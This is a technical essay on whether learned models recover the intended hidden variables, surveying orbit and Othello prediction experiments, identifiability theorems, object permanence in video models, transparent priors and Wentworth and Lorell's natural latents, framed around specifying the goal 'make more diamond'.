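Lewis could not separate green from grue by causes alone, because every green emerald that people have seen was also grue. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed that some properties are objectively more natural than others. A few, like mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and the rest are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. On his account, a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word, so "green" refers to green rather than grue because green is more natural. The proposal would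 also give a language to measure programs in, one whose basic terms stand for the perfectly natural properties.

Lewis's idea of natural properties is hard to apply. A programmer would need to know which properties are perfectly natural, or a learner would have to find out from a camera feed, and Lewis did not offer a method for either. The idea would probably work for diamond, which is only a few definitions away from basic physics. For chairs and human flourishing, which are much further away, a more natural property that nobody had in mind might fit most of the examples.

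### Orbits without gravity

These arguments show that a network could predict accurately and still have learned the wrong latents, but not that real networks do. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the sun's and planet's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Someone who sees only the planets' positions can predict them well with either method.

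Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. On solar systems not in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and tested how it generalised from a few examples. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily.

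The network did badly. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that summarised its answers, and five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when they applied it to a simple predictor given the true masses and positions, so the examples contained enough information.

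Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. They trained networks to predict the next move, and the networks' top-ranked moves were legal more than 99% of the time. When they then trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. Training that checks only the next move can't distinguish between two such boards. Still, the networks had learned a good deal about the board. After further training to judge which player had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had never trained on Othello moves.

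Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without identifying them as forces, and asked for the remaining values. The answers were mostly poor. The test used only five solar systems, and the models have since been superseded, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) questions the practice of testing a network by adapting it. Its subtitle claims that "invasive adaptation corrupts latent physics", and the extra training in Vafa's experiments does change the network before it is measured. But Vafa's Othello results give some reason to doubt that this fully explains the findings. Those experiments measured how consistently a network treats different move sequences that lead to the same board, on a scale where 1 is perfect.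 The transformer scored 0.775 after 10 steps of extra training and 0.714 after 500, so far less training raised the score only slightly. Vafa's team did not report the same comparison for the planets.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

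When a network trained on orbits was given 100 positions at a time, the dimensions of the ellipse could be decoded from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. When the same kind of network was given just two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. The number of positions therefore determined whether the network's internal model was closer to Kepler's or Newton's, even though the training orbits were the same. The Keplerian network also predicted better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise, so selecting for accuracy would have rejected the network that better represented the forces.

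This solution is less general than it may appear. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only a planet's position and velocity. They also gave the sun the same mass in every simulation, whereas in Vafa's simulations it varied by a factor of ten. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network limited to two could not have inferred the pull of a sun of unknown mass.

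### One skull, two networks

The orbit networks might have failed a harder test of prediction. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this doubt by using small networks that each draw one image. A network takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished image shows its response to every possible input. The networks come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from sets of 15 and letting the site produce variations.

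Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. They then trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. The two pictures look identical. The researchers then drew a picture of each internal neuron's activity. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final layer.

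Changing one weight at a time also affects the two networks very differently. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opens the skull's mouth or makes one eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that mean nothing to a person. Kumar and colleagues call the tidy arrangement a unified factored representation and the messy one a fractured entangled representation.

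Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly, with its features spread across combinations of neurons like the rotated sources u and v. They looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once, and the disorder remained. This makes a simple rotation unlikely, though it cannot exclude every possible re-description. A bigger limitation is that the networks are tiny and each draws only one picture. The evidence about language models is only suggestive. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets it right, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it has a single procedure for addition or just more special cases.

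Follow-up work has looked for the cause of this difference. Kumar and colleagues suspected that the order of learning was responsible, since Picbreeder's users found a symmetrical shape long before they found a skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding process with AI models in place of people. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but had no neat controls for a mouth or eyes. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues found that the wiring matters. When they kept the sparse connections of a Picbreeder network, randomised its weights and retrained it by gradient descent, some of the internal symmetry returned. They also found that orderly internal structure appeared only at certain depths, which varied by image.

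Models that give the same outputs can behave differently once training resumes. Lehman and Stanley built networks by hand to compute |x| symmetrically and compared them with ordinary trained networks that gave the same outputs. They then retrained both kinds repeatedly using only positive values of x. The hand-built networks stayed much more accurate on negative values, because a single weight controls the slope on both sides of zero. This is a reason to care about a system's internals if it will keep learning after its outputs have been thoroughly tested.

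Training can also directly reward a network for having a regular internal structure. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) used a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. When trained to draw a butterfly, the first network produced almost the same picture as an ordinary network, but its neurons were far more regular. Lehman and Stanley worked on both this paper and the original skull study, so an independent replication would be useful. Regular latents may also differ from the ones people have in mind. Someone who meant to teach a network |x| could get a perfectly regular network that computes a triangle wave, which matches |x| on the training data but gives the wrong answer at x = 3.

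## What added assumptions let a learner recover objects from sensor data?

An identifiability theorem shows that any model that satisfies certain assumptions about how the world produces the observations, and fits the data, has the right latents, apart from harmless differences. Two learners may list the diamond and the lamp in different orders or use different scales, but neither can end up with a latent that mixes the two. The assumptions have to come from outside the data, since the data alone fit too many models.

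### Sources that are not bell-shaped

On the bench, a learner could not distinguish the amount of diamond s₁ and the brightness of the lamp s₂ from their mixtures u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, because all four were Gaussian. Suppose instead that s₁ and s₂ are uniform, with every value from −√3 to √3 equally likely, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

The difference shows up in the excess kurtosis, which for a variable with this average and variance is the mean of its fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and negative for a flat distribution with short tails. The mean fourth power of s₁ is 9/5, so its excess kurtosis is −1.2. For u,

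E[u⁴] = (E[s₁⁴] + 6E[s₁²]E[s₂²] + E[s₂⁴])/4 = (1.8 + 6 + 1.8)/4 = 2.4

so its excess kurtosis is only −0.6. Adding independent quantities together gives something closer to a bell curve, and a learner can detect this.

Rotating the sources by an angle θ gives latents with an excess kurtosis of −1.2 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1.2 at 0°, −0.75 at 30° and −0.6 at 45°. A learner can try every angle and keep the one where the excess kurtosis is furthest from zero. This recovers s₁ and s₂, possibly in the opposite order (at 90°) or with their signs reversed (at 180°). If the sources are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so the learner can't use it to choose between angles.

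The method works whenever the sensors add up the sources in different proportions. The learner first combines the readings into uncorrelated quantities with a variance of 1, and then only has to find a rotation. The method fails for a camera, because its pixels are not weighted sums of the sources.

### Side information

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) describes two ways to address this problem, which are to restrict how the sources combine or to assume more about the sources themselves. (ICA stands for independent component analysis, the search for independent latents.) Khemakhem and colleagues took the second approach, using side information that the learner observes alongside each reading, such as the time or the context. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) gives past values and class labels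 as other examples.

The time of day could help a learner even if the two sources on the bench are Gaussian. Suppose both have a variance of 1 in the morning, but in the afternoon people keep adjusting the lamp and its variance rises to 4. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of s₁ and s₂, so it is 0 in the morning and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the afternoon. A learner that requires its latents to be independent at both times can therefore rule out u and v. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would still be 0, so contexts help only if they affect the sources differently.

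The theorem for complicated sensors has the same form. If the latents are independent within each context and their distributions differ enough between contexts, the observations determine the latents up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one, which may stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

The independence assumption can easily be false. If the owner turns up the lamp whenever there is a diamond to look at, the amount of diamond and the brightness are correlated even within a single afternoon. A learner that requires independence will then reject the correct latents. The theorem also describes the limit of infinite data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither this result nor a closely related one from 2019 gives any guarantee for a finite sample, so a programmer with a month of video can't use them to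 work out how close the learner is to the correct latents.

### Interventions

Causal representation learning tries to recover both the latents and the causal relations between them, often using data from before and after a change to the system. A common assumption, called "sparse mechanism shift", is that each change affects only one or a few of the mechanisms that produce the latents. The work on single cells applies this assumption to comparisons between cells that researchers have disturbed and cells they have not.

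On the bench, suppose someone fixes the lamp at two units above its average. The distribution of s₁ stays the same. The average of u moves to 1.41 and that of v to −1.41, and the variance of each falls from 1 to 0.5. The intervention therefore changes both latents if the learner uses u and v, but only one if it uses s₁ and s₂. Unlike the independence assumption, interventions still help if one source affects the other. For example, if the lamp brightens automatically when a diamond appears, fixing the lamp breaks that link and leaves the amount of diamond unchanged.

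The approach can go wrong when the available actions don't match the latents people care about. Suppose a robot arm always puts down a stone and turns up the lamp in one movement, raising s₁ and s₂ by the same amount. Then u rises and v stays the same, so a learner that looks for sparse changes will select the wrong latents, u and v.

Intervening on the hidden state can also distinguish models that intervening on a sensor cannot. Holding one of the closed box's two sensors with a magnet did not distinguish model A, with its imperfectly copied hidden bit, from model C, with its "both 1" state. Putting an object in the box does distinguish them, because both sensors should then report it about 79% of the time under A and 100% of the time under C. But this experiment needs a person who already knows what an object is and can put one in the box, so the person supplies part of the answer.

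### One object per pixel

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) makes assumptions about how a scene turns into an image, but none about how the latents are distributed. Each object has a slot, a group of latents such as its position, size and colour. The image is x = f(z₁, …, z_K), where z_k is the slot of object k.

The main assumption, compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one slot. If I_k is the set of pixels that change when slot k changes slightly, then the sets for different slots cannot overlap.

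They also assume irreducibility, which prevents a single slot from covering two objects. The rank of a set of pixels is roughly the number of independent ways those pixels can change. A slot is irreducible if, however one divides its pixels into two parts, the rank of the whole is less than the sum of the ranks of the parts. Suppose a stone has three latents, for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. Changing any of them affects both the left and right halves, so each half has a rank of 3. The whole stone also has a rank of 3, which is less than 3 + 3. If the slot held two separate pebbles, one with a single latent and the other with two, the pebbles would have ranks of 1 and 2, which add up to the whole slot's rank of 3.

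Brady and colleagues prove that a learner will then put exactly one object in each slot, provided that its encoding loses no information and that each pixel it draws depends on only one of its own slots. To see the idea of the proof, suppose there are two stones with three latents each, and the learner has two slots of three numbers. Suppose also that it uses the first slot for the left halves of both stones. Drawing half a stone takes all three of that stone's latents, so the slot would need six numbers but has only three. The learner must therefore either lose information or use the second slot to help draw some of the same pixels, and each violates one of the conditions.

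The theorem doesn't require independence, which is an advantage because objects in the same scene often go together. A coffee cup makes a table more likely, but people still regard them as two objects.

Brady and colleagues trained 180 networks on artificial data that met their assumptions. The networks that reconstructed the data well and kept their slots from overlapping recovered the true slots. They also tested three existing methods on images of two to four simple shapes. One was slot attention, which starts with several random slots that compete for each part of the image. Each slot updates from the parts it wins, and after a few rounds the network redraws the image from the slots. This training doesn't explicitly require one slot per pixel, but networks that came closer to meeting the theorem's two conditions generally separated the objects better. The results didn't match the theory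 perfectly. Each slot had 16 numbers, far more than it takes to describe a shape, and the extra numbers seemed to store information about other objects.

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which such representations also work for combinations of objects that the learner has never seen together. This matters for a machine that will rearrange the world, because it may create such combinations.

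The one-object-per-pixel assumption fails for translucent or reflective things, and a diamond is both. A pixel that shows a diamond may depend on the stone, the cloth behind it and the window reflected in it. The lamp is a clearer exception because its brightness affects every pixel. Brady and colleagues note that the assumption also fails where one object partly hides another, since pixels on the border depend on both.

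A completely hidden object causes a worse problem. If a diamond is behind a screen, moving it slightly doesn't change the image, so many scenes produce the same image and no encoding of that image can recover which one is real. A learner has to use earlier observations and assume something about how objects behave while hidden.

### What counts as an object to an infant?

In *Core knowledge* (2007), the developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler describe three assumptions that infants use to recognise objects and predict their motion. Cohesion means that an object moves as a connected, bounded whole. Continuity means that it moves along an unbroken path and does not pass through obstacles. Contact means that objects affect each other's motion only when they touch. On this account, a physical object is anything that behaves in these ways, whatever it looks like or is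 made of.

The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which infants watch possible and impossible events. They tend to look longer at the impossible ones, which psychologists interpret as surprise. Renée Baillargeon's studies suggest that infants represent hidden objects from about three and a half months of age.

As Brady and colleagues suggest, cohesion is close to irreducibility, because the parts of a thing that moves as a whole share a position. Their theorem concerns single images, so it has no counterpart to continuity.

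These principles would help a machine find the stone on the bench but not identify it as a diamond, since a glass copy is just as cohesive and follows the same kinds of path. A heap of diamond dust isn't an object under these principles, though Yudkowsky's definition of diamond includes every properly bonded carbon atom in it.

### Do video models keep track of hidden objects?

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network could learn such expectations by watching ordinary video. The network, Meta's V-JEPA, has an encoder that turns video into an internal representation and a predictor that fills in the representation of missing parts. The researchers showed it pairs of videos that differed in one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They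 measured the network's prediction error and treated a larger error as surprise.

V-JEPA made larger prediction errors on the impossible video in 98% of pairs in a test called IntPhys, where guessing would give 50%. On two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel, it scored 66% and 62%. A smaller version scored 85.7%, 70.7% and 72.1% on the parts of the three tests that concern object permanence, the principle that hidden objects still exist. Untrained networks scored between 51% and 55% on the same parts. Garrido and colleagues concluded that these expectations about objects don't have to be built in. However, the smaller version did no better than untrained networks on solidity in either of the tests that measured it separately. The researchers also used whichever length of video before each prediction gave the highest score, so the results are best cases.

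The scores fell sharply on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder test with realistic scenes, longer occlusions, and cameras that sometimes look away and back. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using each model's best settings for each column.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, overall | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
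| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 58.8 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 100 | 99.3 |

Bordes and colleagues warn that the permanence subsets are small, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The gap between the models and people is much too large to be explained by the small subsets. Newer versions of Gemini have since come out, so the scores shouldn't be read as the current limit for language models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used a different measurement and found a similar result for video models. It trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of video generators and encoders, including a larger V-JEPA 2, and the classifiers reached only about 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2.

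Surprise may also be a poor measure of what a network expects. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on rendered scenes of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, although it should stop on the platform and fall through the opening. The network's average error was higher when the ball stopped in both cases, so with the platform its error was higher for the possible event. If the experimenters had used only the opening, the results would have suggested that the network had learned about support. This test concerns solidity and support rather than permanence, but the permanence scores above for the V-JEPA models depend on the same kind of error.

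Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, avoided the problem by examining V-JEPA 2's prediction for the hidden region itself. They made two versions of each scene, identical except that only one had a moving ball in that region, and checked which version the prediction resembled more. In one size of the network, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes immediately after the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The same network did better with a stationary ball, which its predictions retained in 41% of scenes on average. Also hiding most of the rest of the image, as V-JEPA's training does, extended this network's memory of a moving ball to 1.1 seconds but did not help the other two sizes.

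The encoder's representation contained the missing information. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a simple classifier could detect from the encoder's representation of the box whether the ball was inside. Its accuracy stayed between 91% and 100% for three and a half seconds. The same kind of classifier, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second. If a planner used such a predictor to count diamonds, putting a diamond in a drawer would look almost the same as destroying it.

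Xie and Alanwar largely fixed this by training the network for 3,000 more steps on artificial scenes in which a ball goes into a box. The network then predicted the ball in every test scene. This result is less impressive because the training and test scenes came from the same software, but the network also predicted the ball in 85% to 97% of scenes with backgrounds from real video.

The extra training raised the network's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did training with no boxes. Even training on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned object permanence. Xie and Alanwar studied mainly one family of models, in rendered scenes, and did not test the newer V-JEPA 2.1.

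Video generators make related mistakes that anyone can see. For *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) produced 9,600 videos with 23 models. In a typical case, a cat starts to jump onto a bed, and the camera turns away and then back. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns, but the models tended to resume the scene where the camera had left it. Increasing the size of one model, Wan, from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score for showing returning objects in the correct state from 0.66 to 0.62.

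*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on continuing videos in which objects were hidden or about to collide. After three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth. When a turntable carried a cup with a ball under it to the far side, Seedance 2.5 showed a different cup being lifted, the one now in the ball's old position. A model the researchers trained for these tasks handled both cases correctly and was ranked third overall by 20 human raters. However, its training scenes came from the same 150 generators as the test scenes, and the ranking measures only which models people preferred, not how often they were right.

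Even if a model matches people's accuracy, it may not use the same concepts. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% on a set of video physics questions and people scored 74.2%, but the model got different questions wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, groups of people agreed with each other at 0.91, while the model agreed with people at only 0.48.

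### A prior that people can read

The theorems above restrict how latents relate to data. Yudkowsky instead suggests replacing AIXI's unrestricted programs with a "transparent prior", which allows only hypotheses written in a language that people know how to search.

His simplest example, which he calls unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network. It consists of variables for each moment, arrows showing which variables influence which, and a table of probabilities for each variable given those that influence it. For the closed box, the network might have a variable that usually keeps its value from one minute to the next, with an arrow to each sensor. Even if nobody had named this variable, a programmer could see that it influenced both readings.

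Yudkowsky hoped for a richer language for writing hypotheses, with objects, causal relations and categories arranged by similarity. The simplest good explanation of the data might then already include diamond as a category. Such a language need not limit what the learner can predict, because it could still express a hypothesis for every computable sequence of observations.

His own objection is that a language general enough to express any computable pattern can also describe a computer running any program. The learner's best hypothesis might be a clearly labelled causal model of a machine that runs an unreadable program and sends the results to the camera. Programmers could read the whole hypothesis without being able to find the diamonds in it.

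A learner that prefers short hypotheses may still use a readable language to simulate an unreadable program. Suppose that a readable model of the room takes 5,000 bits, that an unreadable program makes the same predictions in 3,000, and that describing a machine to run the program takes another 1,000. The simulation is then 1,000 bits shorter than the readable model, so a prior like AIXI's gives it 2^1000 times the weight. A transparent prior works only if its language describes the actual world so efficiently that simulating a computer wouldn't shorten the description. Nobody has shown that any particular language meets this condition. Forbidding long simulations might help, but it is hard to say in general what counts as one.

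### Which latent is the diamond?

Even if the learner recovers the right latents in a form that people can read, someone still has to say which one is intended. Yudkowsky proposed searching the model for a known structure. For example, a search could find diamond in a model that represents protons, neutrons and electrons by looking for things made of six each of three kinds of part, with each thing bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. But a practical machine would probably represent a stone as a single object most of the time, with no atoms for the search to find, and nobody has a comparable description of a chair.

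Under these theorems, a representation can count as correct and still have ambiguities that matter when specifying a goal. The theorem about objects allows any reversible scrambling of the numbers within a slot, so it guarantees that all the information about the stone is in one slot, but not that any single number separates diamond from glass. The stronger theorems do separate individual latents, but don't determine their order or direction. If a learner has recovered 20 latents, there are 40 possible goals of the form "increase this one" or "decrease this one". At most one of them means "make more diamond", and the learner can't tell which from the camera's data.

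## When do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

It would be enough for the owner of the diamond machine if its latents, however strange, always determined whether a stone was diamond. Some rule would then translate them into the owner's concept, even if the machine hadn't recovered every latent correctly. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts, which implies that such a translation should often be possible. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved conditions under which one agent can be sure that it exists.

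### Two agents with the same predictions

In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, have learned separate models, M_A and M_B, of the same environment. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as a morning video and an afternoon video of a stone on a bench. Alice explains the observables with a latent Λ_A and Bob with a latent Λ_B. Each latent may be a large collection of variables.

The agents must make the same predictions about the observables:

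P[X₁, X₂ | M_A] = P[X₁, X₂ | M_B]

Each agent's latent must also satisfy a condition called mediation:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

The latent therefore accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Someone who knows its value learns nothing more about the afternoon video by watching the morning one. The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls in the same way, because earlier rolls help to predict later ones only by revealing the bias.

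Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are some functions, so either observable alone determines the latent. For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, since any one patch reveals it.

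A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. You can estimate the temperature from any moderately large region of the gas, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about those in a distant region.

To see why redundancy gives Alice her guarantee, suppose the two videos have only the stone's material in common, and either video is enough to tell diamond from glass. Suppose also that Bob's latent has some value λ that leaves both materials possible. Bob's latent is a mediator, so the videos are independent given λ, and there is some chance that the morning video shows a diamond and the afternoon video shows glass. But both videos always show the same material. This is a contradiction, so Bob's latent must determine whether the stone is diamond. The same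 argument works for any mediator.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the morning video as his latent, because it mediates trivially, as the first sensor's reading did in model B of the closed box. If Alice's latent is a function of each latent Bob might use, it must be a function of the morning video. Bob could also use the afternoon video, so Alice's latent must be a function of that too.

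The translation may work in only one direction, because Bob's latent could contain details that Alice's leaves out, such as what he had for breakfast, as long as it still mediates. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. The one-way translation helps the owner of the diamond machine because it requires only the owner's concept to be natural. The machine's latents only have to explain what the observables share, which a good predictive model should do anyway.

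Wentworth and Lorell also argue intuitively that minds would tend to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information of any mediator, so a system that must make predictions through a narrow channel has a reason to use it. It also contains the most information of any redundant latent, so a system that must keep working when one of its inputs fails has a reason to track it. They don't prove that real systems behave like this.

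### A biased coin and a closed box

Real latents rarely meet either condition exactly, so the theorem has a version that allows for errors. It measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits. An unseen flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and anything known has an entropy of 0. The redundancy error ε_red is the largest uncertainty about the redundant latent, H(Λ | Xᵢ), that can remain after seeing just one observable. The mediation error ε_med measures how far the observables are from being independent given the mediator. With two observables, the uncertainty about the redundant latent given the mediator is at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

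In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, finds the median, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The median shows only whether most of the flips were heads. Carol starts out thinking every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The bias mediates between the batches exactly, so ε_med is 0. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median. There is significant uncertainty only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. The uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit, which suggests an average of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Calculating the remaining uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, well below this bound.

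The median is not a natural latent, however, because it doesn't mediate. If Carol knows only that most flips were heads, the bias could still be 0.55 or 0.95, and the exact number of heads in one batch would help her predict the other.

The hidden bit in model A of the closed box has the opposite problem. It mediates between the two sensors exactly, but each sensor copies it correctly only 88.7% of the time. After one reading, the uncertainty about the bit is

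−0.887 log₂ 0.887 − 0.113 log₂ 0.113 ≈ 0.51 bits

The theorem then allows an error of up to 1.02 bits, which guarantees nothing because the bit itself has only 1 bit of entropy. No informative latent of these two sensors is exactly natural. An exactly natural one would have to be computable from either reading alone, always with the same result, but the readings disagree 20% of the time.

More sensors can fix this. Suppose the box has twenty sensors that each copy the hidden bit with the same reliability. Let X₁ be ten of them and X₂ the other ten. Either group leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, so every mediator determines it to within about 0.01 bits. A single sensor's reading no longer qualifies as a mediator, because the other nine sensors in its group would still help predict the second group. So with enough sensors, a learner can't explain what the sensors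 share by treating one sensor's reading as the object. But if a decoy could set off all twenty sensors, the hidden bit might only mean that something set them off.

Grouping observations also affects Wentworth and Lorell's error bound. The bound grows with the number of observables, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observables.

### When does the guarantee fail?

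A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and the observables are independent once that feature is known. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. They describe a system that changes at random, step by step, where one part of the state almost never changes while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. The lasting part should then be a natural latent between an early state and a late one. A diamond on a bench is a plausible case, since it stays diamond while its position and the light change.

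The requirement that the agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ is more troublesome, even though they may disagree about other observables. A machine that distinguishes diamond from glass much better than its owner will often predict the next frame differently, so the theorem may not apply in the very cases where the machine knows more. The owner could choose observables that both of them predict well, but would then have no guarantee about the other observables.

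Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way. Suppose the stone is always in the left half of the picture and the lamp's brightness changes every hour. If X₁ and X₂ are videos from different days, they share the stone but not the brightness. If they are the left and right halves of a single frame, they share only the brightness. The same footage can therefore give different natural latents depending on how one splits it, and the theorem gives no rule for choosing the split.

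The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail badly when agents disagree slightly about the data. Wentworth and Lorell made this point themselves in a 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A tiny mixture gives a small probability to a very different account of how the data arose. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be strings of a million random bits. Alice thinks there is a 99.9% chance that X₂ is a copy of X₁ and a 0.1% chance that the strings are unrelated. Bob thinks the reverse. Whichever is true, one agent will have given the data about a thousandth of the probability that the other did, a difference of only ten bits, which is tiny for strings this long. Yet the entire string is nearly a natural latent for Alice, while a natural latent for Bob can contain almost no information.

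In this case, Alice and Bob could settle the matter by comparing the first twenty bits of the strings. They couldn't do this if they disagreed about a situation neither had encountered, such as how a stone would behave under a manufacturing process the machine hadn't yet invented.

Even at best, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Λ_B stands for all of Bob's latents together, so the function that gives Alice's concept could depend on millions of numbers in a way nobody would ever discover. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of matching words to natural latents. The theorem therefore helps show that a machine has the concept of diamond, but it doesn't locate the concept or tie a goal to it.

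The shortage of worked examples is another reason for caution. Wentworth and Lorell calculate one case, the coin, and informally discuss gases, dice and slowly changing systems, all of which are close to physics or statistics. For friendship or honesty, it is much less clear what the observables would be, or whether any natural latent over them would match what people mean. Chairs may be difficult too. A throne and a beanbag have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so an agent that never sits might have no use for the concept. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that some concepts may be so useful that nearly every agent learns them, and that experiments can eventually show which ones. Most experiments so far have compared neural networks with each other.

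### Do vision and language models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that images and text are both projections of the same world, so a good enough model of either will represent that world. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks have similar internal representations.

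Because each network has its own coordinates, Huh and colleagues compared which things each network represents as similar instead of comparing the networks' internal numbers directly. If a language model represents the words "apple" and "orange" as close together, a vision model should represent pictures of apples and oranges as close together.

Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model. They then measured the overlap, which is the average fraction of items that appeared on both lists. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.01. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with the vision model DINOv2 and a small language model, and found an overlap of 0.135. This is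 well above chance, but fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average.

Huh and colleagues reported that the overlap rose as the models became more capable. They suggested that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. They also proved that, in an idealised world, a certain family of learners will represent two events as similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance. The measure is pointwise mutual information, log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))). If red and orange each appear in 10% of image patches and appear together in 4%, this is log₂(0.04/0.01), or 2 bits. A learner would get the same value from any kind of data that preserved these frequencies. Huh and colleagues noted that real data often don't preserve everything. For example, you can't tell from the word "apple" whether the apple is red or green.

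#### Does size inflate the scores?

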